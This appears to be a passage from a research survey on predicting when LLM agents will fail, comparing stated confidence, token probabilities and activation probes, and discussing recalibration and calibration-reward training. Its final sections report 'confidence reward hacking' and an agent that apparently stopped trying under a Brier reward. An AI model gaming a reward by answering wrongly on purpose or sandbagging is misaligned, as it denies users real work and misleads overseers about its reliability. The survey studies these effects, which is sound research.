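Reading a web page changes nothing, so an agent can abandon a search without consequence. But commands create and alter files, so an early mistake may limit what the agent can do later. Li and colleagues argue that this makes early confidence more informative. They found fewer switches on Terminal-Bench, with an average of 2.1 per run and none in half of the runs. This fits their explanation, but the two kinds of task also differ in subject, length and feedback.

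### Why do the results disagree?

The hardest results to reconcile are the AUROCs of 0.51 to 0.58 for reviews of finished patches and 0.79 to 0.87 for the last step on Terminal-Bench, because both come from agents working with computers and use confidence stated after the work is done.

Sample size probably doesn't explain a gap this large between the reviews in Kaddour and colleagues' test and the final results on Terminal-Bench. The intervals for the reviews end at 0.70 for GPT-5.2-Codex and 0.67 for Claude, below all three of the final results on Terminal-Bench. Those results come without intervals and are based on only 89 tasks, so the true gap may be smaller than it looks. Within Kaddour and colleagues' test, chance could easily account for the early forecasts doing better than the reviews.

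Pooling runs is not an obvious explanation either, because both studies compare runs of different tasks. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) shows that a forecast can get a good AUROC in such comparisons just by recognising hard tasks. Pooling matters more for forecasts made during a run, because both studies place them by percentage of the run completed, which a live system can't calculate.

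The choice can reverse a result. In Lin and colleagues' test on HotpotQA, Qwen2.5-32B was underconfident at its first step but overconfident in the first quarter of its runs. A three-step run has no step in its first quarter, so the first-quarter result included only longer runs, which usually failed.

Another possible explanation is that models judge their work less accurately in the conversation where they produced it. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, had models write patches for software issues and rate them from 0 to 10. When a model saw its patch in a new conversation, as part of the user's message, its ratings separated working patches from failed ones with an AUROC of 0.99. The AUROC fell to 0.92 when the model rated the patch in the next turn of the same conversation, and to 0.89 when it rated the patch in the same reply. Rating patches in the same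 conversation raised the scores of wrong patches more than those of right ones.

This result implies that a separate reviewer should do better than the agent that did the work. The opposite happened in the two conflicting studies, so authorship can't explain the gap between them. Authorship may help explain another disagreement, about the level of confidence during a run. The Claude Sonnet models grew more confident when they judged their own work in progress, while Claude Opus 4.5 grew less confident when it read the record of another agent's run. But the models and prompts also differed, which could account for the disagreement instead.

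Kaddour and colleagues tested directly whether models favour their own patches, using 25 tasks. Both GPT-5.2-Codex and Gemini rated GPT's patches higher. GPT gave its own patches an average of 74% and Gemini's 51%, while Gemini gave GPT's patches 91% and its own 72%. GPT also solved more tasks overall, so the ratings may reflect better work rather than favouritism.

A more promising explanation is the evidence available to the judge. The reviewers in Kaddour and colleagues' test couldn't run the code and didn't see the record of the run. An agent on Terminal-Bench has read the output of its own commands, including any errors, before it gives its final confidence. A web research agent may have found a page that matches every clue. An experiment by Li and colleagues also supports this explanation. They had another model, GLM-5.1, monitor GLM-4.7's BrowseComp runs for signs of trouble, such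 as repeated failed searches. Halfway through the runs, the monitor's AUROC was 0.68, compared with 0.56 for the agent's own confidence. At the end, the agent's AUROC was higher, at 0.93 compared with 0.81 for the monitor.

An agent may also need feedback before it can make a useful forecast. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (Hathidara, 2026) tested Qwen2.5-7B on the household tasks in ALFWorld. In a check on 64 tasks, the model always stated exactly 50% confidence at the first step. Over the first three steps, as it began to see the results of its actions, its confidence distinguished steps in successful runs from those in failed runs with an AUROC of 0.69.

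Being able to run code isn't enough, though. The agents in Barkan and colleagues' test could run code, but only four of the ten ranked their results significantly better at the end. A coding agent can run every check it thinks of and still miss a case where its code fails. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* (2026), which tested 17 models on much longer command-line tasks, found that agents that stopped early had often failed to check their work properly. Telling models about earlier failures also has limited value. In another of Barkan and colleagues' experiments, models were offered coding tasks one at a time and learned the result of each one they attempted before the next offer. Half of the tasks were too hard for them, yet after eight offers every model still expected to succeed more than half the time.

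The choice of models remains a possible cause, because the two studies have no model in common and Li and colleagues used only open-weight ones. Li and colleagues' five models had similar final AUROCs on web research, from 0.82 to 0.88, but the OpenAI and Claude models in Barkan and colleagues' test changed in different ways as they worked. The best way to settle the question would be to ask both the working agent and a separate reviewer for forecasts on the same coding runs, with and without permission to run tests.

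### Which signal works best?

Stated confidence was the best signal for web research. At the end of a run, it had an average AUROC of 0.85, while the token-probability measures averaged between 0.66 and 0.70 even with the best way of combining their values over the run. For the single clicks in Kumar and colleagues' benchmark, by contrast, stated confidence was usually weak for open-weight models. A model that has finished a search can take into account everything it has read when it states its confidence, while token probabilities mainly reflect how predictable its wording is.

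Agreement among runs predicted failure almost as well as stated confidence did. Li and colleagues tested semantic entropy over eight complete runs on two models, and its average AUROC was 0.82, compared with 0.84 for stated confidence. It did better than stated confidence on Humanity's Last Exam and worse on the other two sets. Because it gives one score per question, it can't identify which of the eight runs went wrong.

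The order was different for a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, which Hathidara tested on household tasks, text games and online shopping. Before any special training, the average entropy of the model's tokens predicted success better than its stated confidence in all three settings. The AUROC of stated confidence was between 0.46 and 0.58. Hathidara scored every step of a run, so these results are more comparable to Li and colleagues' halfway results than to their final ones. Oh and colleagues averaged each signal over the run on customer-service tasks, and found that neither stated confidence nor token probabilities were consistently better.

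| Task | When | Stated confidence | Token probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web research, five models | Last step | 0.85 | 0.66–0.70 |
| Web research, five models | Halfway | 0.60 or less | Lower than stated confidence |
| Household tasks, games and shopping, one 7B model | All steps | 0.46–0.58 | Higher than stated confidence |
| Customer service, two models | Average over the run | 0.52–0.69 | 0.47–0.66 |

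Kaddour et al. and Barkan et al. measured only stated confidence, so their results don't show whether another signal would have given an earlier warning. None of these studies tested hidden-state probes, which did better than stated confidence in Kale's text experiments and on most clicks. The web research study used open-weight models, so training a probe on the first half of those runs could show whether the activations contain a warning that is missing from the stated confidence.

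## Do failure predictors recognise a failing run or only a hard task?

A failure predictor may detect that a run is going wrong, or it may only recognise a task that the agent usually fails. Recognising hard tasks is enough to decide which tasks to attempt, but deciding whether to stop an attempt requires information about that run. Most published tests don't separate the two abilities.

### Stopping agents with hidden-state probes

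The most encouraging evidence that an agent's activations contain an early warning of failure comes from *Doomed from the Start* (Ruan, Huang and colleagues, 2026). The study tested three small models on TextCraft, a game in which the agent makes an item by following multi-step recipes, and WebShop, a simulated online shop. Each model made 800 runs in each setting, with eight per task in TextCraft and four per task in WebShop.

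After each of the first six rounds, a logistic regression used the activations at the last token of the agent's action to predict whether the run would fail. In TextCraft, its AUROC after the first round was 0.86 for Qwen-2.5-7B and 0.81 for Qwen3-1.7B. In WebShop, the AUROC for Qwen3-1.7B rose from 0.591 after the first round to 0.896 after the third.

The researchers used these probes to stop runs. After each round, the system ends the run if the probe's failure score is above that round's threshold. Every check can stop a run that would have succeeded, and the mistakes add up. Two checks that each let through 98% of successful runs may together let through only 96%. Ruan and colleagues therefore set all six thresholds together:

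1. Score each run with a probe trained on other tasks.
2. For each round, consider six possible minimum shares of successful runs to let through, from 85% to 100%. Six choices in six rounds give 46,656 combinations.
3. For each combination, set the thresholds on 20% of the tasks, with an allowance for small samples.
4. Simulate every combination on another 20% of the tasks. Keep the one that saves the most tokens while letting through the target share of successful runs plus a margin of two percentage points.
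5. Test it on the remaining 60%.

These are the percentages of generated tokens saved, compared with the best system that checks only once:

| Setting | Model | One check, 90% of successes kept | Up to six checks, 90% kept | Up to six checks, 95% kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextCraft | Qwen-2.5-7B | 40.1 | 60.2 | 45.0 |
| TextCraft | Llama-3.2-3B | 22.0 | 34.7 | 17.2 |
| TextCraft | Qwen3-1.7B | 29.9 | 47.3 | 26.8 |
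| WebShop | Qwen-2.5-7B | 19.2 | 35.9 | 20.6 |
| WebShop | Llama-3.2-3B | 2.8 | 24.7 | 13.6 |
| WebShop | Qwen3-1.7B | 8.3 | 54.9 | 41.5 |

The share of successes kept was close to the target on average, but it varied. In a separate check on TextCraft with Qwen-2.5-7B, it fell below the 90% target in 4 of 20 random splits of the tasks. Signals visible from outside the model, such as token probabilities and error messages, were less useful than activations. For Qwen3-1.7B in WebShop, they saved 9.9% of tokens at the 95% target, compared with 41.6% for the activation probe.

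These results don't establish that the probes recognise failing runs rather than hard tasks. Keeping the training and test tasks separate prevents a probe from memorising a task, but it can still detect that a new task looks hard. The rise from 0.591 to 0.896 suggests that the probe picks up something about the run, since the task stays the same. But the task's difficulty may become detectable only after the model's first search, and the later scores leave out runs that have already ended. Ruan and colleagues ran every task several times, so they could check this with their existing data, but they report AUROC only for runs pooled across many tasks.

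### Pooled and within-task AUROC

In *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction*, EsfandyariDoulabi and colleagues use two coding tasks from the Django web framework to show how recognising a failing run can be confused with recognising a hard task. An agent attempted each task ten times, solving one nine times and the other once. A predictor that never sees a run could give each one its task's failure rate, which is 0.1 for the easy task and 0.9 for the hard one.

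The 20 runs contain ten successes and ten failures, which make 100 pairs of one success and one failure. In 81 pairs, the success comes from the easy task and the failure from the hard one, so the predictor ranks them correctly. In 18 pairs, both runs come from the same task and their scores tie. In the last pair, the success comes from the hard task and the failure from the easy one, so the ranking is wrong. Counting each tie as half, the AUROC is (81 + 9)/100 = 0.90. Within each task, every pair is a tie and the AUROC is 0.50.

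The same predictor would also do well in a test of early stopping. If it stopped every run of the hard task, it would end nine of the ten failures and let nine of the ten successes finish, which meets a 90% target. If all runs used the same number of tokens, it would save half of them. A predictor can therefore save many tokens without any information about individual runs.

Pooled AUROC compares all successful runs with all failed ones. Within-task AUROC compares only runs of the same task by the same model, a combination that the researchers call a unit. If $w$ is the share of pairs in which both runs come from the same unit, then

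$$A_{\text{pool}}=w\,A_{\text{within}}+(1-w)\,A_{\text{cross}}$$

In the Django example, $w$ is 0.18, $A_{\text{within}}$ is 0.50 and $A_{\text{cross}}$ is 81/82 (0.988), so the pooled AUROC is 0.18 × 0.50 + 0.82 × 0.988 = 0.90.

$w$ is tiny when there are many tasks. It was at most 0.0007 in the collections of agent runs that EsfandyariDoulabi and colleagues studied. Even if a predictor's within-task AUROC rose from 0.5 to 1, the same-unit pairs would raise its pooled AUROC by less than 0.0004.

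### How well can a predictor do without seeing the run?

The researchers call a predictor like the one in the Django example a difficulty oracle. For the pooled test, they calculate the failure rate from the other attempts, so that a run's own outcome can't help to predict itself. These are the results on 80,036 coding runs by three Llama 3 models:

| Predictor | Pooled AUROC | Within-task AUROC |
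|---|---|---|
| Difficulty oracle | 0.945 | 0.500 |
| Text of the issue and name of the code repository | 0.598 | 0.500 |
| Agent's behaviour in the first 2 turns | 0.644 | 0.517 |
| First 5 turns | 0.686 | 0.543 |
| First 10 turns | 0.722 | 0.599 |
| First 20 turns | 0.746 | 0.653 |

The behavioural predictors use features such as message lengths, repeated actions and errors. They barely separate successful and failed runs of the same task, although their pooled scores look useful after a few turns.

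The oracle shows how much task difficulty could explain, but a developer could not use it on a new task because it needs the results of earlier attempts. The practical version, based on the issue text, scored only 0.598. Difficulty is easier to judge in other collections, such as LiveClawBench, a set of assistant tasks. There, the difficulty level and subject area that the benchmark's creators assigned to each task gave a pooled AUROC of 0.826. Predictors that used the agent's early behaviour scored 0.732 to 0.752 pooled and 0.498 to 0.542 within task.

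Early in a run, two existing monitors also predicted failure better than chance when runs from different tasks were pooled, but were close to chance (an AUROC of 0.5) when comparing runs of the same task. Automata, which summarises a run as a sequence of states, had a pooled AUROC of 0.565 and a within-task AUROC of 0.507 after one turn. EarlyEval had a pooled AUROC of up to 0.72 before the agent had done anything, but its within-task AUROC after one step was between 0.49 and 0.52.

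### Do activations add anything?

Early in a run, the activations may contain a warning that the behaviour does not show. To test this, EsfandyariDoulabi and colleagues used runs from *Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents* (Silva, Tu and Monperrus, 2026), in which two open-weight models made up to ten attempts at each of 500 coding tasks. They fed the stored tokens back through each model and trained linear probes on the activations at four layers after turns 1, 3, 5 and 10.

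The average within-task AUROC was 0.509 for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and 0.513 for Laguna-XS.2. After correction for multiple tests, only one combination of turn and layer was significantly above chance, with an AUROC of 0.551 for the Qwen model. On pooled runs, three simple measures of the run's length so far beat the best Laguna probe at every turn. Probes could identify the code repository almost perfectly, so the activations did contain other information.

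The Laguna test was large enough to rule out a within-task AUROC of about 0.554 or more, but not one of 0.53. It also excluded runs longer than 16,000 tokens. The researchers trained the probes on runs from all tasks together, which rewards a probe for detecting task difficulty. A probe trained only to distinguish between runs of the same task might find a different direction in the activations. The researchers tried this kind of training with behavioural features on the Llama runs, and within-task AUROC after five turns was still only 0.547.

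Silva and colleagues had found a stronger signal in the same collection for a different question, whether the current version of the code passed its tests. Their probes predicted this with an AUROC of up to 0.83. This score also pools tasks, and because the code fails its tests at the start of a run, a probe could score higher by recognising how far the run has got.

A probe may predict poorly early in a run because the agent's success depends on a choice it hasn't made yet. In that case, no early signal can predict the outcome. *It's the Problem, Not the Path* (Bulut, 2026) found evidence of this on mathematics problems by letting two small models continue several times from the same unfinished reasoning. In 148 cases where some of the first four attempts succeeded and others failed, Bulut added four more attempts. In 55 of these cases, between three and five of the eight attempts succeeded,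 so the reasoning written so far had not settled the outcome.

### Later turns and weaker agents

The signal within a task got stronger as a run went on for Llama, but not for Qwen3-Coder-480B, a stronger model. Among Llama runs that lasted at least ten turns, within-task AUROC rose from 0.509 after the first turn to 0.598 after the tenth. Both figures come from the same runs, so short runs dropping out can't explain the rise. Across 67,074 Qwen3-Coder-480B runs, within-task AUROC stayed between 0.49 and 0.50 from turn 2 to turn 20.

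Failures of weaker agents seem easier to recognise. Across the 17 models on LiveClawBench, within-task AUROC fell as capability rose (correlation −0.66). It was 0.832 for the weakest model and 0.444 and 0.490 for the two strongest. Each model's value is noisy because the collection has only about 1,000 same-unit pairs, or about 60 per model. The Llama runs show the same pattern, with an AUROC of 0.636 for the 8B model after ten turns and 0.569 for the 405B model.

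This may partly reconcile the critique with the results on TextCraft and WebShop, where the models had only 1.7 to 7 billion parameters. A small model that misunderstands the shop or writes invalid commands may fail in immediately visible ways.

*Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart* (Wang, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) describes FailFast, a small language model trained to predict failure from the task description and the agent's last eight steps. Part of the training used pairs of successful and failed runs of the same task at a similar stage, so the model couldn't tell them apart by task difficulty. FailFast relies on signals from later in the run and raises no alarm in the first 20 steps. With thresholds set to stop about 5% of successful runs, it saved 14.6% to 20.4% of tokens across four models. On Qwen3.6-27B it saved 20.4%, compared with 11.4% for a rule that used only the step count.

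FailFast therefore detects more than run length, but task difficulty still seems to contribute to its predictions. With the threshold set to stop 15% of successful runs, it caught 58.1% of failures, and a version without access to the recent steps caught 44.9%.

Restarting the agent from scratch produced results that also point to task difficulty. At the 25% setting on Qwen3.6-27B, a fresh attempt succeeded after about 20% of correct alarms, where the original run would have failed, and 72% of false alarms, where it would have succeeded. The new attempt usually ended the way the original would have, so the task must account for much of the outcome.

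### Checkpoints that reveal the ending

Many studies test predictors after a fixed fraction of each run, such as 25%. This leaks the run's total length, because if the first quarter contains ten steps, the whole run has about 40. Failed runs are often longer, so a predictor can score well just by counting steps. This doesn't work on a live run, because its total length isn't known until it ends.

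EsfandyariDoulabi and colleagues measured the effect on Automata. Its AUROC was 0.630 at 25% of the way through a run, but 0.566 after a fixed number of turns that covered a similar amount of the run. The run's final length alone gave an AUROC of 0.614.

Li, Yu and colleagues also used fractions of the run for the halfway forecasts they tested on web research. Those forecasts were already weak, so if there was any leak, a live system would do even worse.

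### When does stopping early pay?

Even a correct alarm may not be worth acting on. Suppose finishing a run would take another 80,000 tokens, and the agent could solve one other task for every 200,000 tokens it spends elsewhere. Continuing is worthwhile if the chance of success is above 80,000/200,000, or 40%. If the agent usually solves this task 90% of the time, an alarm justifies stopping only if it lowers that chance to below 40%. By Bayes' rule, the alarm must be more than 13.5 times as common in failing runs as in successful ones. For a task that the agent solves half the time, the ratio only has to exceed 1.5. A developer who starts with the tasks most likely to succeed therefore needs a very good monitor.

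To find out how good, EsfandyariDoulabi and colleagues replayed recorded runs under a fixed token budget and counted how many different tasks the agent solved. They compared three approaches:

- **Choosing tasks.** The system favours tasks with a high estimated chance of success for their cost, starting from another model's results and updating as it goes.
- **Stopping runs.** The system takes the tasks in turn and stops a run when Automata predicts failure after five turns.
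- **Both together.**

Choosing tasks worked well. With a budget of 2 million tokens, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B solved 162 tasks this way, 53 when it took tasks in turn, and 173 when tasks were chosen using their true success rates. For Laguna-XS.2, stopping runs led to 17 to 49 fewer solved tasks than choosing tasks did. Adding the monitor to task choice lowered the total by 0.6 to 4.2 tasks, which is not a significant difference.

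In simulations with monitors of different quality, early stopping for Laguna-XS.2 did better than task choice alone only when within-task AUROC reached about 0.84 with a budget of 10 million tokens, or 0.93 with 5 million. The early monitors actually tested had scored between 0.50 and 0.55. For Qwen3-Coder-480B, even a perfect monitor didn't help until the budget reached 25 million tokens.

These break-even points apply only when there are other tasks to work on. A user with a single task can't use the saved tokens on an easier one, and a company that mainly wants lower bills may accept losing some successes. Ruan and colleagues measured tokens saved rather than tasks solved, so their savings don't conflict with the replay results. The replay also gave every method for choosing tasks the average number of tokens each task uses, which a developer wouldn't know in advance for new tasks.

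A predictor that recognises only hard tasks can still help a developer decide which tasks to attempt, which to give to a stronger model and which to leave to a person. Within-task AUROC does not measure this benefit. It also leaves out every task that the agent always solves or always fails, even though stopping early is clearly right when the agent always fails.

### Do the results on text questions share the problem?

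When a test has one answer per question, $w$ is zero and the AUROC depends only on comparisons between different questions. Kale's experiments had this design, and so did the click tests, which had one click per instruction. Their scores therefore don't measure how well a signal distinguishes right from wrong answers to the same question.

Bulut shows that task difficulty alone could explain much of a failure predictor's performance. On 192,315 answers by DeepSeek-R1 to mathematics problems, the success rate of the other attempts at the same problem predicted whether an answer was correct with an AUROC of 0.873. Most problems had only one other attempt.

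Bulut also rebuilt a published probe that predicts success from the first four tokens of a model's reasoning. Its AUROC was 0.849 when pooled across problems, but 0.496 within the 22 problems that had enough right and wrong answers. A probe trained to ignore differences between problems reached a slightly better 0.556 after 32 tokens, but most of that signal came from three problems that the model rarely got wrong.

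The main counterexample is the synthetic logic test in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, where a probe ranked the correct answer above an incorrect one 74% of the time. But the signal seems to depend on how early each response gives its answer. Over a larger set of pairs, the probe was right 76% of the time when the incorrect response gave its answer earlier than the correct one did, and 52% of the time otherwise, so it may be detecting that the model is rushing. A simple classifier that used only the words did about as well, and on grade-school mathematics the probe's 53% was not clearly above chance.

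Good calibration doesn't solve the problem either. Taubenfeld, Sheffer and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs*, sampled 30 answers per question from nine instruction-tuned models on four sets of reasoning questions. They measured how often each signal ranked a right answer above a wrong one to the same question:

| Signal | ECE after temperature scaling | Right answer ranked higher |
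|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence, 0 or 1 | 0.005 | 52.2% |
| Stated confidence, 0 to 100 | 0.046 | 56.1% |
| Token probability of the response | 0.090 | 59.0% |
| Probability of "1" when asked to rate the answer 0 or 1 | 0.030 | 62.3% |

The best-calibrated signal was the worst at choosing between answers. It was also the least useful for weighting votes among the sampled answers.

How much this matters depends on what the signal is for. Kale's signal was meant for deciding whether to pass a question to a search engine or a larger model, and knowing that the question is hard is enough for that. Choosing among several answers, or abandoning one line of reasoning for another, requires a signal that differs between good and bad attempts at the same question.

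Signs of difficulty and signs of correctness also appear at different times. *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested four scores based on token probabilities with five reasoning models on mathematics and science questions. All four were better at separating easy questions from hard ones than at separating right from wrong answers to the same question. Signs of difficulty appeared early in the reasoning, while the weaker signs of correctness came mostly near the end, much as they do in agent runs. Zhou and colleagues used the early scores to decide how many answers to sample and the late scores to weight the votes. Compared with always sampling 256 answers, this raised accuracy from 78.7% to 79.5% and used 82% fewer tokens. The savings came from the early scores, and the benefit of weighting the votes varied between models.

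## Can recalibration or training repair an agent's confidence?

A developer can correct an agent's confidence with a formula fitted to recorded runs, or train the agent to give more accurate estimates. Prompting takes less work, but even when coding agents were prompted to look for bugs, their forecasts were worse than a constant forecast of their success rate. Any repair can lower the calibration error just by bringing average confidence closer to the success rate, without better separating successful runs from failed ones.

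### Fitting a correction to the whole run

Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026), in *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, developed Holistic Trajectory Calibration (HTC), which estimates the chance that a finished run succeeded. It has three steps:

1. Record the probability of every token the agent wrote.
2. Summarise the run in 48 numbers. Nineteen describe how confidence changes from step to step, 14 describe the first and last steps, ten describe how much the probabilities vary within a step, and five describe the run's size and shape, such as its number of steps.
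3. Feed these numbers into a logistic regression fitted on runs with known outcomes. A penalty on large weights limits overfitting. In the version described here, it also sets many of the weights to zero.

The model is small because labelled runs are expensive. When Zhang and colleagues trained on 100 to 400 runs, HTC's errors were lower and varied less than those of neural networks that used the raw sequence of probabilities.

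The main tests used GPT-4.1 as an agent that calls tools by writing Python code, with about 500 questions per dataset. SimpleQA contains short factual questions and GPQA contains graduate-level science questions. Each cell gives ECE, then AUROC:

| Questions | Stated confidence | Last step's token probability, temperature-scaled | HTC |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | 0.121, 0.655 | 0.071, 0.698 | 0.068, 0.752 |
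| GPQA | 0.454, 0.593 | 0.139, 0.610 | 0.102, 0.706 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 0.656, 0.614 | 0.436, 0.628 | 0.031, 0.644 |

On SimpleQA and GPQA, HTC ranked runs better than a rescaled score from the last step did, so the earlier steps added useful information. On Humanity's Last Exam, expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.436 to 0.031, but the ranking barely improved.

Nearly all of that fall comes from learning how rarely the agent succeeds. The reported ECEs and Brier scores imply a success rate of about 10%. A constant forecast of 10% would have an ECE of zero and a Brier score of 0.09, compared with HTC's 0.090. The temperature-scaled score was also easy to beat, because temperature scaling cannot move a probability from above 0.5 to below it.

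### What happens on new tasks

The transfer tests separate the success rate from the ranking. Zhang and colleagues fitted HTC on one dataset and applied it unchanged to another. MMLU-Pro contains multiple-choice questions on many subjects:

| Fitted on | Tested on | ECE | ECE if fitted on the test dataset | AUROC | AUROC if fitted on the test dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | HotpotQA | 0.070 | 0.082 | 0.732 | 0.729 |
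| SimpleQA | GPQA | 0.304 | 0.102 | 0.629 | 0.706 |
| MMLU-Pro | StrategyQA | 0.028 | 0.055 | 0.689 | 0.665 |
| MMLU-Pro | Humanity's Last Exam | 0.504 | 0.031 | 0.645 | 0.644 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | MATH-500 | 0.748 | 0.048 | 0.698 | 0.816 |

The version fitted on MMLU-Pro ranked runs on Humanity's Last Exam as well as the version fitted on that exam, but its probabilities were far too high. The version fitted on Humanity's Last Exam gave probabilities that were far too low on MATH-500, which is much easier. Transfer worked well between SimpleQA and HotpotQA, which are both factual, but this depended on the model. With GPT-4o, the same transfer gave an ECE of 0.141.

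If only the success rate has changed, a developer can correct the scores without refitting the model. *Testing-Driven Reliability Audit of Trajectory-Based Early Outcome Prediction for LLM Agents* (2026) points to research on this problem, which statisticians call label shift. If the success rate was $\pi$ in the old setting and is $\pi'$ in the new one, the standard correction turns a score $c$ into $c'$:

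$$\frac{c'}{1-c'}=\frac{c}{1-c}\times\frac{\pi'/(1-\pi')}{\pi/(1-\pi)}$$

If 80% of the old runs succeeded but only 10% of the new ones do, the formula changes a score of 0.80 to 0.10 and a score of 0.95 to 0.35. The developer needs only enough labelled runs to estimate the new success rate, but the formula assumes that successful runs look the same in both settings, and that failed runs do too. The formula could not fully repair the transfer from SimpleQA to GPQA, where the ranking also got worse.

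Zhang and colleagues also fitted one general calibrator on seven other datasets and tested it on 165 GAIA tasks. Its ECE was 0.118, better than the 0.142 of a version fitted on GAIA itself, which had far fewer runs. But its AUROC was worse, at 0.647 compared with 0.686. Its Brier score was 0.245, so its probabilities were hardly more useful than forecasting 50% for every task, which gives a score of 0.25.

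A calibrator can also get a low ECE on GAIA without capturing much about how agents fail. One fitted on GPQA alone had an ECE of 0.134 on GAIA, although its AUROC was only 0.537.

HTC's results look much better when the seven datasets are pooled, with an AUROC of 0.843, higher than on any of them separately. The five features of the run's size and shape reached 0.783 on their own. Pooling helps because a calibrator can score well by telling the datasets apart when easy arithmetic and expert questions are in the same test. Failure predictors are affected in the same way. The data include only about one run per question (3,446 in total), so they can't show whether HTC can tell a good attempt from a bad one at the same task.

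### Rewarding accurate confidence

HTC leaves the agent unchanged. The alternative is to train the agent with a reward that depends on its stated confidence as well as its answer. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, introduced a widely used version called reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR). If $y$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $q$ is the stated confidence, the reward is

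$$R=y-\lambda\,(q-y)^2$$

with $\lambda=1$. The subtracted term is the Brier score for one answer. HyperClick, the method for training confidence in clicks, uses a similar term.

To see what this encourages, let $p$ be the true chance that the answer is right. The expected reward is

$$\mathbb E[R]=p-\lambda\,p(1-p)-\lambda\,(q-p)^2$$

The last term is zero when the model states $q=p$ and negative otherwise, so the model does best by stating the true chance. With $\lambda=1$, the other terms add up to $p^2$, which grows with $p$, so the model also does best by giving the answer most likely to be right. For an answer with a 70% chance of being right, stating 70% earns 0.49 on average and stating 100% earns 0.40.

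This no longer holds with a larger penalty. With $\lambda=2$, a model that has a 30% chance of being right and reports 30% confidence gets an average reward of −0.12, while a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence gets 0. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, call this confidence reward hacking. They prove that the Brier reward is safe from it only for $\lambda$ up to 1, and report that hacking occurs on real datasets when the reward allows it. Replacing the Brier term with a logarithmic one also allows hacking, because the penalty for a confident error has no limit. At a 50% chance of being right, the honest report would get an average reward of 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19.

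Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions supplied with paragraphs of text, some of which lacked the facts needed. They compared RLCR with a reward for correctness alone, and with a second 7-billion-parameter model trained to judge the first one's answers. The last three columns are averages over six other datasets:

| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Other datasets, accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
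|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Correctness only, with a separate judge | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

RLCR's confidence ranked answers almost as well on the new datasets, but its calibration error rose from 0.03 to 0.21, still less than half that of the model trained only for correctness. RLCR also ranked answers on the new datasets better than the separate judge did, which suggests that it learned something more general than which HotpotQA questions are hard. However, these tests used single answers to text questions, without tools.

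### When the agent stops trying

Xuan and colleagues applied the same idea to agents that search Wikipedia, after their pilot study had found high confidence in wrong answers when models used search. Their framework, Calibration Agentic RL (CAR), trains an agent to search, answer and state its confidence. They were concerned that RLCR leaves no gap between the worst reward for a right answer and the best reward for a wrong one. They therefore tried $\lambda=1/3$ and a new rule, the margin-separated calibration reward:

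$$R=\begin{cases}1+b_1\bigl[1-(1-q)^2\bigr] & \text{if the answer is right}\\ -b_2\,q^2 & \text{if it is wrong}\end{cases}$$

Here $b_1$ and $b_2$ are positive weights. With both set to 1, the rewards compare as follows:

| Answer and stated confidence | Brier, $\lambda=1$ | Brier, $\lambda=1/3$ | Margin-separated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, 90% | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.99 |
| Right, 0% | 0 | 0.67 | 1 |
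| Wrong, 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong, 90% | −0.81 | −0.27 | −0.81 |

With $\lambda=1$, an agent that states 0% earns nothing whether its answer is right or wrong, so it has no reason to find the right answer. With the other two rules, a right answer always earns more than a wrong one.

The margin-separated reward encourages honest confidence only under one condition. Setting the derivative of the expected reward to zero gives

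$$2p\,b_1(1-q)-2(1-p)\,b_2\,q=0,\qquad\text{so}\qquad q=\frac{p\,b_1}{p\,b_1+(1-p)\,b_2}$$

This equals $p$ for every $p$ only if $b_1=b_2$. If an answer has a 60% chance of being right, the best report is 75% when $b_1$ is twice $b_2$, and 43% when $b_2$ is twice $b_1$. Tan and colleagues derive a general condition for honest rewards, which also requires equal weights here.

With equal weights $b$, the new rule equals $(1+b)\,y-b\,(q-y)^2$, which is the Brier reward with $\lambda=b/(1+b)$, multiplied by $1+b$. Setting $b=1/2$ gives the $\lambda=1/3$ version, multiplied by $3/2$.

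Each cell gives accuracy, ECE and AUROC. The agents trained on Natural Questions and HotpotQA, so SimpleQA-verified, a checked subset of SimpleQA, was new to them:

| Model | Reward | Natural Questions | SimpleQA-verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | Correctness only | 43.1%, 0.528, 0.600 | 34.8%, 0.610, 0.702 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Brier, $\lambda=1$ | 22.3%, 0.091, 0.941 | 21.2%, 0.027, 0.983 |
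| Qwen2.5-3B | Brier, $\lambda=1/3$ | 44.5%, 0.307, 0.677 | 35.8%, 0.203, 0.740 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Margin-separated | 45.5%, 0.303, 0.699 | 36.6%, 0.192, 0.763 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Correctness only | 61.1%, 0.363, 0.563 | 40.7%, 0.441, 0.776 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Brier, $\lambda=1$ | 65.2%, 0.221, 0.693 | 24.4%, 0.050, 0.940 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Margin-separated | 69.3%, 0.238, 0.637 | 40.9%, 0.150, 0.837 |

The full Brier reward gave the 3B agent by far the best confidence scores on Natural Questions but cut its accuracy by almost half. Its ECE and Brier score were both 0.091, and the two match when an agent states only 0% or 100%. The figures are consistent with an agent that states 100% on 31% of the questions and gets 71% of those right, then states 0% on the rest and gets almost none of them right. The agent trained only for correctness had answered 43% of the questions correctly, so the agent trained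 with the Brier reward had probably stopped trying on many that it could have answered. Its AUROC of 0.941 is also misleading, because an agent can easily predict failures that it causes itself.

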